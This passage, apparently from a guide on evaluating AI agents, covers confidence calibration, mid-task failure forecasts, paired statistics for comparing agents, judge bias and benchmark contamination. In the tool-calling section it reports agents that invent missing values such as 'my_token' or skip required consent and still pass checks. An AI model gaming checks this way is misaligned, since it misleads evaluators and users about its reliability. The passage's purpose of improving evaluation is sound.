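Reported confidence can be used to accept the episodes above some threshold and send the rest to a person. The share of episodes accepted is the coverage, and the share of accepted episodes that failed is the risk. Lowering the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve. In the ten-episode example, accepting everything gives a risk of 50%, while accepting only the episodes reported at 0.9 gives 50% coverage and a risk of 40%. A perfect ranking would have no risk at that coverage. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the reports. Lin and colleagues note that it also ignores the consequences of stopping partway through a task, when some of what the agent has done may be irreversible.

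The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, derive it for an agent that has prepared a tool call and must decide whether to execute it. Let R and W be the values of executing a right call and a wrong one, and let H_R and H_W be the values of holding back a right call and a wrong one. The agent should execute if its confidence exceeds

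τ = (H_W − W) / ((R − H_R) + (H_W − W))

For the refund, R is 1 and W is −3. If holding back means declining, both H values are 0 and τ is 75%. If it means asking the customer, both H values are 0.9 and τ is 97.5%, as in the original refund example.

At the 75% threshold, the agent in the ten-episode example would pay all five refunds for which it reports 0.9. Only 60% of these are correct, so it would lose an average of 0.6 per refund. After recalibration, its highest report is 0.6, so it would pay none. If a wrong refund cost only 1, the threshold would be 50%. The original agent would then pay all ten refunds and break even, while the recalibrated agent would pay only the five it reports at 0.6 and gain 1 in total.

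Subramani and colleagues turn this into a score, the expected tool-calling utility. A right call earns 1, a wrong call loses a set penalty and holding back earns 0. They tested it on 750 requests covering 50 tools. The table shows the average utility per request for Llama3-8B. (The ECE here is a smoothed version that needs no bins.)

| Source of confidence | ECE | Penalty 1/9 (τ = 10%) | Penalty 1 (τ = 50%) | Penalty 9 (τ = 90%) |
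|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own token probabilities | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

MICE decodes an output from each of the model's intermediate layers, measures how similar each output is to the final tool call, and trains a classifier on these similarities and the token probabilities. With a penalty of 1 for mistakes, it scored three times as high as simple recalibration, although their ECEs were practically equal. When the penalty was small, the choice of confidence estimate made little difference because nearly every call was worth executing.

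The experiment used one dataset and three Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it tested single tool calls instead of whole tasks. MICE needs access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models don't provide. MICE did no better than recalibration on tools absent from its training data. An evaluator can compute the utility score from any reported probability, so the score has none of these limits.

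King and colleagues used a similar score, averaged over all thresholds, on which rejecting every result scores 0. Qwen's claim-by-claim estimates scored between 0.08 and 0.37 on the three benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's direct estimates scored −0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, −2.48 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and −2.17 on SkillsBench. The average penalizes overconfidence heavily because it includes thresholds with very large penalties, and at low thresholds all the methods did about equally well. But when a wrong result does serious harm, a team that accepted the office agents' work based on GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates would have done better to reject all of it.

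## Scoring confidence while the task is still running

When an agent reports its confidence at the end of a task, the user can only accept or reject finished work. If the refund agent reports 60% confidence just before paying, the shop can still stop the payment, which it can't do if the report comes afterwards. Paying at that confidence loses 0.6 on average and declining loses nothing, so the earlier report lets the shop save an average of 0.6 by declining.

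The same 60% would matter less if the agent were only about to fetch the delivery notes, since a lookup can't send money to the wrong person. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish the risk of failure from the advantage of intervening, which is the expected value if someone intervenes minus the expected value if the agent continues.

A mid-task forecast should estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far, not whether the current step looks right. An agent can be right to read the delivery notes and still issue the wrong refund, and it can waste a step and still succeed. Lin and colleagues asked two small open models for both judgments at every step in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. Late in the episodes, both models were underconfident about their steps and overconfident about the outcome.

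### Why step confidences don't multiply

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong forecast for the whole task, even when every step confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and a single toss of a fair coin decides both. The agent correctly reports 50% for each step, and the product is 25%. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

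For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the joint chance is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. In the coin example, ρ is 1 or −1, so the second term adds or subtracts 1/4. The error is small for two reliable steps. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the joint chance must lie between 80% and 90%, and the product is 81%. But over 20 such steps the product is 12%, while the true chance could be as high as 90%.

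In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues counted a step as successful if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance that all 20 succeed, but the actual figure was 62%. The product is too low because successes tended to occur together.

When the product of the step confidences is too high, the likely cause is overconfidence in the individual steps. If an agent reports 95% confidence at each of four independent steps but is right 80% of the time at each, the product is 81%, while the true chance of completing the task is 41%. The researchers found the same effect in chains of four unrelated questions, where ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one set-up with measurably correlated errors, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.47, while correlation shifted it by only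 0.05.

### Mistakes that the agent repairs

The product rule also assumes that a task succeeds only if every step does. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong 20% of the time, and the agent repairs half of its mistakes. The product rule gives a success rate of 64% (0.8 × 0.8), but the task succeeds 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Adding the correlation term doesn't correct this error, because the formula still gives the chance that both steps go right the first time.

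An evaluator could instead count a step as successful if the task can still be completed afterwards. The probability of completing the task is then exactly the product of the steps' success probabilities, each conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. But nobody can observe during a run whether the task can still be completed, which is what the forecast was meant to estimate.

Qwen3.5-9B reported 86% confidence, on average, in its first wrong step in ALFWorld. According to ALFWorld's built-in planner, the model later got back to a position as close to the goal as before the mistake in 60% of the episodes with a wrong step, but only 10% of all episodes with a wrong step succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this low success rate to the steps used to undo mistakes. Task difficulty could also explain it, since harder tasks cause both more wrong steps and more failures. The published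 rates imply that about 22% of the episodes without a wrong step also failed.

King and colleagues' claim-by-claim method, the Confidence Reasoning Graph, also multiplies confidences, but the claims are about the finished result, such as that the reported bug is fixed. A mistake that the agent later repaired doesn't make any of these claims false, so it doesn't invalidate the method.

Multiplying the confidences still treats the claims as independent, and the result depends on how finely the model splits them. Five claims at 90% each give 59%, and ten give 35%. The method also needs a finished record. Halfway through a task, "the bug is fixed" may be false only because the agent hasn't got to it yet.

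### Scoring the checkpoints

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) for scoring mid-task forecasts, where a trajectory is the record of an episode. The evaluator chooses checkpoints by a rule that ignores the agent's confidence, such as every step or every fifth step. At each checkpoint the agent forecasts its chance of eventual success, and the evaluator pairs each forecast with the episode's final outcome. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE computed over all these checkpoint pairs instead of over episodes.

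Each episode contributes a forecast at every checkpoint, so long episodes count more. All the checkpoints in an episode share one outcome, so margins of error should come from resampling whole episodes. If the forecasts can stop an episode, the evaluator should disable that control during the test. Otherwise, the forecasts will determine which checkpoints exist.

Combining checkpoints from different turns can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success, and its forecasts are scored at turns 2 and 10. All 100 episodes reach turn 2, and 70 of them eventually succeed. By turn 10, 50 of the successful episodes have finished, and 20 of the 50 still running will succeed. The success rate over all 150 checkpoints is (70 + 20) / 150, or 60%, so TC-ECE is 0. But the forecast was 10 points too low at turn 2 and 20 points too high at turn 10, when a warning would have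 been most useful.

The signed gap shows this by subtracting the success rate of the episodes that reach a given step from the average forecast at that step. The worst single-step ECE is less reliable because small groups of episodes produce large errors by chance. In a simulation of a perfectly calibrated forecaster on one of the researchers' datasets, the worst step's ECE was typically 2.2 times the overall figure.

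### Competing with a step counter

Many failing episodes run until the turn cap, so how long an agent has been working can help predict failure. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the agents' forecasts with a baseline that uses only the step number and estimates the chance of success at each step from other episodes. The baseline must not use the current episode's final length, because that wouldn't be available to a live monitor. Including it raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65 in the first test below.

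| | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | 6 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Success rate | 66% | 72% | 51% | 32% |
| Signed gap, early steps | −0.10 | +0.25 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Signed gap, late steps | +0.29 | +0.61 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
| TC-ECE, stated forecast | 0.125 | 0.248 | 0.209 | 0.650 |
| TC-ECE, step number | 0.046 | – | 0.021 | 0.009 |
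| AUROC, stated forecast | 0.59 | – | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC, step number | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

All four models were overconfident late in their episodes, and for each the gap between confidence and success had grown since the early steps. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Qwen2.5-32B's overall TC-ECE of 0.125 does not show that the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

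The stated forecast ranked episodes better than the step number in some tests but not in others. Gemini's forecasts ranked episodes better but were much worse calibrated. Qwen2.5-32B's advantage could be due to chance, since two thirds of its episodes had exactly three steps. In ALFWorld, the step number was better on every measure. It was closely tied to the type of chore there, since the easiest type took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

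Llama's AUROC of 0.29 could reflect the timing of its forecasts rather than backwards judgments, because the AUROC also compares forecasts made at different steps. Llama's average forecast rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten, when nearly all the episodes still running were failures. That rise alone could push the AUROC below 0.5, even if the model could tell which of two episodes at step 20 was more likely to fail. The researchers warn that a monitor would do better to ignore Llama's forecasts, but comparing forecasts made at the same step would show whether its judgments were backwards. The step number can't distinguish between two episodes at the same step.

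Recalibration did little to help. Lin and colleagues fitted one correction for all steps, which could change the forecasts but not reverse their order. For Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, it moved nearly every forecast to 11%, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful episodes. TC-ECE fell below 0.001, but the forecasts no longer contained useful information.

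The product of an agent's step confidences can also reflect how many steps it has taken, because each factor below 1 lowers the product. At 95% per step, the product is 77% after five steps and 36% after twenty, whatever the agent is doing. In ALFWorld, the running product of Qwen3.5-9B's step confidences had an AUROC of 0.73, statistically indistinguishable from the step number's 0.76. This suggests that the product mostly tracked episode length, although nobody tested it on episodes at the same step. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, where episode lengths hardly varied, the product ranked episodes better than the step number did (0.63 against 0.56), so it must also have contained other information.

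### Weak signals in research, stronger ones in coding

*Last Step Matters* tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on hard research questions, allowing up to 80 tool calls. Halfway through an episode, the agents' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60, and no signal based on token probabilities did better. Even 90% of the way through, every signal was below 0.70. At the end, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85.

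The paper attributes the weak early signal to agents changing direction. In one episode, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. It then found the right person and finished at 95%. The agent had given its early confidence ratings while pursuing searches it soon abandoned. On BrowseComp, 87% of episodes had at least one such change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per episode. For one model, confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last change and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it, whether the questions were easy or hard.

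The wording of the confidence question may also have weakened the signal. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to retrieve useful information, which is a poor substitute for asking how likely the agent is to succeed. This mismatch also makes the paper's calibration figures hard to interpret. For example, average confidence halfway through was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. The researchers tried two other prompts on one model, and the signal was again weak at the start. But those prompts asked whether continuing on the current path would lead to the right answer. An agent that expects to abandon a bad path could correctly report low confidence and still succeed. A better test would ask for the chance of eventual success, including by changing course.

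Confidence was more informative on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. Halfway through, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. A plausible explanation is that commands change files, so early mistakes are harder to recover from than a bad search, and only half of the episodes contained a switch. But research and coding tasks also differ in other ways.

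In the mid-task part of their programming study, however, Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as the work went on, whether the run eventually succeeded or failed. A drop in confidence was therefore not in itself a sign of failure. It could still help predict failure if it were larger in the failing runs, so an evaluator should compare the two groups at the same point in the task instead of tracking one average across all runs.

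For research agents, *Last Step Matters* recommends waiting until the end to check confidence, then restarting if it is low. With similar numbers of steps, this gave higher accuracy than making the agent reflect whenever its confidence dropped, for both models and all three benchmarks tested. Restarting is safe when the agent has only read web pages, but it doesn't undo actions such as issuing a refund. An outside monitor may give earlier warning. In a small test on BrowseComp, a second model that watched for repeated failed searches had an AUROC of 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

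### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Training can improve early forecasts, but the agent may only learn to predict how hard a task is, not whether a particular attempt will succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard task. It reports 80% confidence in every easy attempt and 20% in every hard one. Its overall AUROC is 0.83, but its AUROC within each task is 0.50 because its confidence doesn't distinguish the attempts that succeed from those that fail.

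*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* measures these abilities separately. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B attempted each training task in ALFWorld six times. At every step it forecast its chance of success, c, and received a reward that included

1 − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if not. Expected reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. The researchers tested four variants of this training.

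| | Before training | After training, range over four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20% | 19% to 20% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| AUROC, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| AUROC within the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The fall in ECE is the least impressive of these changes. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. As the paper acknowledges, much of the improvement therefore came from the agent learning to report low confidence because it usually fails.

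The better ranking at the first step shows that the agent learned something about the tasks too. It made its first forecast after choosing an action but before seeing the result, so it had little information beyond the task itself. Training didn't detectably improve the ranking of attempts at the same task, but that comparison included only 7 to 13 tasks with both successes and failures, so it could have missed a modest gain.

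In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the ranking of attempts did improve early in each episode. AUROC within the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not rise over whole episodes. This result comes from a single training run and needs repeating.

The study also used recorded episodes, where training raised AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79 to 0.86, matching or beating the trained agent in two of the three. After the researchers removed the influence of both factors, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so it reflected more than step number and output length.

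### Reading the whole record

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words instead of asking the agent to report its confidence. It summarizes these probabilities in 48 features, which cover changes between steps, variation within a step, the first and last steps, and the overall size of the record. A logistic regression turns the features into a probability of success. The researchers chose this simple model because labelled episodes are expensive, and it gave more stable results than neural networks with only 100 to 400 episodes.

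On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a version that selects the most useful features had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the last step's probabilities alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, the AUROC was 0.64 compared with 0.60, but ECE fell from 0.69 to 0.03. As with outcome-based training, much of that fall may come from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. The recalibrated alternative had an ECE of 0.44, but it used temperature scaling, which can't bring a forecast below 50%, so Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison.

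These scores are for finished runs, and some of the features, such as the last step and the total number of steps, don't exist until the run ends. The paper proposes applying the same approach to partial runs. Evaluators who do this should fit and score it on partial records, and include the step number as a baseline because length is one of the features.

### Low confidence with two possible causes

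Even if an agent forecasts its success well, a low number doesn't show whether the work is difficult or the request is unclear, and asking the user a question helps only in the second case. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the agent estimate, at every step, its confidence that its action moves the task forward and the probability that the request lacks essential details. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the program makes the agent ask the user.

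The paper tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. It scored the decision to ask with F1. Like Ask-F1, this combines precision and recall, but it counts episodes instead of individual questions and gaps. On the household tasks, F1 was 73% higher on average than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than when the agent could also see that number from earlier steps.

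The new method had agents report two numbers instead of one, and it added a rule that forced them to ask a question. Agents with a single number could also ask, but they had to decide for themselves. Part of the gain may therefore come from the rule, since models in Sun's experiments recognized that information was missing and stopped searching anyway. Testing the two numbers without the rule would show how much each part contributes. Neither number is a forecast of the final outcome, so an evaluator who wants to score such a forecast with TC-ECE would have to ask for it separately.

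## Comparing two agents on all the measures

A shop adds a rule that makes its refund agent ask about unclear requests, and must decide whether to use the new version or keep the old one. The new version will probably pay fewer wrong refunds, but it may finish fewer tasks and bother more customers. Suppose a test of 200 tasks gives these results for agent A, without the rule, and agent B, with it.

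| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 70% | 64% |
| Wrong action | 28% | 10% |
| Declined | 2% | 26% |
| Questions per task | 0.2 | 1.5 |

A perfect agent could complete every task in this test, sometimes after asking a question, so each decline is a lost success.

### Holding everything else constant

Both agents should have the same tasks, tools, turn cap, simulated user and scoring. They should also run in the same harness, unless the shop is choosing between complete products that each come with their own harness.

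*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how much the harness can affect success rates. In a minimal harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the 500 programming issues in SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness in which DeepSWE had trained, they solved 34.9% and 34.4%. Models also changed rank between harnesses in AM-Bench.

The simulated user can matter as much. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two small models, Qwen3-8B and xLAM-2-8b, on τ²-Bench, once with GPT-5.4 playing the customer and once with each model playing its own customer. Each pair gives Qwen3-8B's success rate first, then xLAM-2-8b's.

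| Who plays the customer | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 for both agents | 44.7% / 5.3% | 28.0% / 46.0% |
| Each model for itself | 11.4% / 29.8% | 38.0% / 24.0% |

In both domains, the leading agent changes between the two sets of runs. The paper doesn't discuss this reversal, and the runs may have differed in other ways, but with the second design we can't tell whether an agent did well because of its own ability or because the customer was easy to deal with.

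The evaluator should also choose a primary measure before seeing any results, as *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) did with its criteria and thresholds. If someone tests seven independent measures at the usual 5% level, two identical agents will differ significantly on at least one about 30% of the time. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every pair of models.

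### Six points on 200 tasks

If the two agents had attempted separate samples of n tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

SE = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n)

With success rates of 0.70 and 0.64 and n = 200 per agent, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 15 points.

Because both agents attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can do better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each task. Tasks that both agents solve, or both fail, then contribute nothing to the estimated gap. Suppose the agents disagree on 40 tasks, of which A alone solves 26 and B alone solves 14. With d for the share of tasks on which they disagree and δ for the difference in success,

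SE = √((d − δ²)/n) = √((0.20 − 0.0036)/200)

or 3.1 points. The interval narrows to −0.1 to 12.1 points, which still just includes zero. McNemar's exact test looks only at the 40 disagreements. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time.

The number of tasks needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, at the 5% level, is

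n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

Reliably detecting a six-point difference would take about 430 paired tasks, or about 960 tasks per agent without pairing. A test with 200 paired tasks would detect it a little less than half the time. The same 200 tasks are enough to show a difference in wrong actions, because the 18-point gap is more than four times its standard error even without pairing.

### Several runs of each task

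Repeated runs reduce the part of the error that comes from the agents' own inconsistency. Miller's general formula separates that part from the rest:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task, each σ² is an agent's average variance between runs of the same task, and each K is the number of runs per task. In the example, the three variances add up to 0.196 with one run each. If run-to-run variation accounts for half of that, three runs per task lower the requirement from 430 tasks to about 285. This raises the total from 430 runs per agent to 855, so adding tasks is the better choice when new ones are easy to write. Even with unlimited runs, the comparison would need about 215 tasks. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming in a game engine, ran each of its 84 tasks 16 times and could still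 reliably detect only differences of 9.2 points or more for the median pair of models.

Because runs of one task aren't independent evidence, the interval should come from resampling by task, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, take every run and every altered version, for both agents.
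3. Recompute the difference between the agents.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

With three runs per task, the correct standard error in the example is 2.6 points. An evaluator who treated the runs as 600 independent pairs would get 1.8 points and wrongly declare a four-point gap significant. The method also works for measures without a simple error formula, such as turns per success or Ask-F1.

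*ParanoiaEval* (2026) compares two versions of each of 200 coding tasks and keeps both versions and all their runs together in this way. The same principle applies to *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), which combines 40 return requests with 10 customer personalities to make 400 scenarios. An interval for new requests should come from resampling the 40 requests, because the 400 scenarios contain only 40 different problems.

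Resampling by task misses anything that shifts a whole run's results. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), one model's average score over the same 200 cases ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 across three runs, far more than independent variation on single cases could produce. The paper therefore adds a test that compares the run averages. Alternating the two agents' runs is a sensible precaution, since a server change would then affect both.

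Bjarnason and colleagues found smaller shifts. Over ten runs of an unchanged agent on 500 tasks, the lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent. This number accounts only for run-to-run variation on those 500 tasks, so a claim about which agent is better on new tasks also needs the ω² term.

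### Results by scenario type

Here is one way the overall results for A and B could break down. Each pair gives A first.

| Scenario | Tasks | Success | Wrong action | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete information | 100 | 90% / 78% | 8% / 4% | 0 / 1.2 |
| Missing detail | 50 | 50% / 60% | 48% / 8% | 0.6 / 2.4 |
| Misleading tool result | 50 | 50% / 40% | 48% / 24% | 0.2 / 1.2 |

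A's overall lead depends on the mix of tasks. In a shop where 70% of requests lack a detail, 20% are complete and 10% involve a misleading result, A would succeed on 58% and B on 62%. The table also shows that B asks more than one question per task when nothing is missing, a fault the shop could fix. The last two rows cover only 50 tasks each, so their ten-point gaps in success could be due to chance.

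### High scores with the wrong kind of move

A breakdown by scenario still misleads if the outcome check passes agents that make the mistake the scenario is meant to expose. Zhao and colleagues found this problem in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling. The multi-turn part has four sets of 200 conversations. In two sets, the agent has what it needs and should call tools. In the third, the user leaves out a required detail, so the agent should ask for it. In the fourth, a necessary tool is unavailable, so the agent should say that it can't proceed.

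The benchmark supplies the missing detail or tool on the next turn. It checks the state of the system, but not on the turn when the agent should have asked or refused. An agent that invents the missing value, such as "my_token", can therefore still pass by calling the tool again with the right value.

Zhao and colleagues classified every reply as a tool call, a question, a refusal or a request for confirmation. Their main measure, gold action recall, is the share of conversations in which the agent gives the right kind of reply at least once. They call choosing the right kind of reply "calibration", but the term doesn't refer to probabilities here. When accuracy, the share of conversations that pass, is higher than recall, some conversations passed without the right kind of reply. The difference between the two is the minimum share that did.

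| Model | Overall accuracy | Missing detail: asked / passed | Missing tool: refused / passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b | 77.5% | 8.5% / 74.5% | 17.0% / 76.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 69.4% | 85.5% / 62.5% | 37.0% / 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6% | 44.0% / 41.5% | 65.5% / 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 85.0% / 39.5% | 66.5% / 45.5% |

The most accurate model, xLAM-2-70b, is an open model trained specifically for tool calling. In at least 66% of the conversations with a missing detail, it passed without asking for it. Gemini 3 Pro asked in ten times as many conversations but had the lowest accuracy of the four, because it often failed to complete the work after asking.

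The wrong calls also reduce accuracy. When the researchers replaced them with a fixed statement that the agent couldn't proceed, accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13 points, and fell in none. This fix wouldn't work in practice because it relies on the benchmark to identify the turn on which the agent should hold back.

Gold action recall can overstate an agent's performance in two ways. It gives credit for the right action on any turn, and counting only the turn where that action was needed lowers Qwen3-8B's recall on missing details from 84% to 66%. Like Ask-F1, it also doesn't penalize needless questions on complete tasks, so the asking rate on those tasks should appear beside it.

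Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in τ²-Bench, whose rules require the customer's consent before every change to the database. Qwen3-14B got consent for 29% of its airline changes, yet 36% of its changes were made in episodes that passed. GPT-5.4 got consent every time, but it was also the model used as the judge.

### The price of a wrong action

To choose between A and B, the shop has to say what a mistake costs. Let a success be worth 1, a decline 0, a wrong action −L and a question −0.02. The average value per task is then

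A: 0.70 − 0.28L − 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.696 − 0.28L

B: 0.64 − 0.10L − 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.610 − 0.10L

B is better when L exceeds 0.086/0.18, or about 0.48. L may be lower than that for an assistant that drafts emails for a person to check, since a bad draft wastes a few seconds. In the refund shop, a wrong refund counts as a loss of 3 and a question as a loss of 0.1, so A loses 0.16 per task and B gains 0.19.

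If the true difference in success is anywhere from 0 to 12 points and the other figures are exact, the break-even point lies between 0.14 and 0.81. It rises from 0.48 to 0.74 if each declined request takes staff time worth 0.2. All of these values are far below 3, so the refund shop can choose B without settling whether A's six-point lead in success is real.

### Composite scores

The best argument for a composite score is that the shop can install only one agent, so somebody has to turn the measures into a ranking. If the table gives no weights, whoever reads it will still trade the measures off against each other, perhaps by looking only at the success rate, which sets L to zero.

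The weights can change which agent wins, even though they look like a technical detail. Suppose a leaderboard averages the success rate with the share of tasks free of wrong actions. With equal weights, B wins by 77 to 71. With 80% of the weight on success, A wins by 70.4 to 69.2. A weight of w on success means that one wrong action cancels out (1 − w)/w successes, so L is 1 in the first score and 0.25 in the second. Few readers would work out these values of L from the published score.

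Cao and colleagues object to letting one measure compensate for another at all, so their six checks disqualify an episode for any violation. But disqualification also sets a fixed penalty, which is the loss of credit for a success and nothing more. An unauthorized refund therefore scores the same as a polite refusal.

A composite score makes sense when its weights reflect how much each measure matters to a particular user, and when the separate measures and the break-even point appear beside it. These priorities vary widely among users of a public leaderboard, so it would do better to publish the measures and let each user choose the weights.

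### Checking the judge

Many of these measures rely on a language model as judge. If θ is the true success rate, q₁ the share of real successes that the judge passes and q₀ the share of real failures that it fails, then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out,

judged success rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

*ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, provides numbers to try this on. Its judge passed 186 of the 202 decisions that people had passed and 12 of the 76 that they had failed, so q₁ is 0.92 and q₀ is 0.84. With those values, A's 70% becomes 69.2% and B's 64% becomes 64.6%. Both rates look about right, but the gap has shrunk from 6 points to 4.6, and detecting it takes at least 70% more tasks. (These figures only illustrate the formula. They concern single criteria instead of whole tasks, and the sample was stratified by the judge's verdict.)

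Solving the formula for θ gives a corrected rate:

θ = (judged success rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the human-labelled sample and the test. With 76 labelled failures, the estimate of q₀ alone has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the agents. Suppose both agents have a true success rate of 64%, but the judge passes 30% of A's failures and only 16% of B's because A describes its failures more confidently. A's judged success rate would be 69.7% and B's 64.6%, a five-point gap between equally successful agents. The reviewers in *Frozen Judges* differed far more than this from one agent to another, so people need to label a sample of each agent's episodes.

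People checking a judge should also label some scenarios of each type. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of research ethics, two judges agreed with the majority of three people on about 91% of responses. Agreement was lowest on covertly worded requests, where the people also agreed least with one another. Measures other than success need to be checked separately. *iPrefBench* (2026) had people label both what a phone agent asked its user and whether it met the task's criteria. It could compare these labels with the judge's verdicts for recall, but doing so for precision was harder because people and the judge divided the requested information into different pieces.

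Disagreement among human annotators limits what such a check can show. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded. Borkakoty and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 5, and annotators gave the same rating only 23% of the time. The study's judge came within one point of the agreed human rating in 84% of cases, but a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of any 2, 3 or 4. Yes-or-no questions about specific events make a judge easier to test.

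Agreement between two models does not replace human labels. Zhao and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92 for their audit, but both raters were copies of Claude Opus 4.7 and may make the same mistakes.

### Memorized tasks and recognizable tests

A model may have seen a public benchmark's tasks in training, which can make its results especially misleading when the tasks leave out information. If the customer in a published task always means order A, a model that remembers this can refund A without asking, and the checker will record a success. To catch this, the evaluator can write a second version in which the same request refers to order B. An agent that relies on memory or habit instead of the conversation will fail the second version.

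For complete tasks, the evaluator can change the names, prices and order of events, then compare how much each agent's success rate drops. If A drops from 70% to 61% and B only from 64% to 63%, memorization is a likely reason for A's original lead. A large drop in both would suggest that the new versions are harder. An agent may also do better in a harness its model trained in, and Bjarnason and colleagues wrote their own minimal one partly to rule this out.

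Scenarios can also contain clues to which condition they belong to, even if the set includes complete tasks. If the question tool appears only in the incomplete tasks, for example, its presence shows that information is missing. Placeholder card numbers and implausible names are also clues. A simple check is to show a separate model the start of each episode and ask which condition it belongs to. If the model can identify the condition from features that real requests wouldn't have, the scenarios need rewriting.

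### From the test to the shop

Reweighting the results by the shop's mix of requests corrects for one difference between test and deployment, but only if the agents handle each type of request in deployment as they did in the test. Simulated customers may not resemble real ones, and real rules are less clear than a benchmark's. Borkakoty and colleagues built their requests around ambiguous clauses in Amazon's return policy, such as the condition that an item be "unused". Four models often reached different decisions on the same request, and each was more consistent with itself than with the others. A comparison based on clear rules can't show which agent will interpret an unclear rule the way the shop would.

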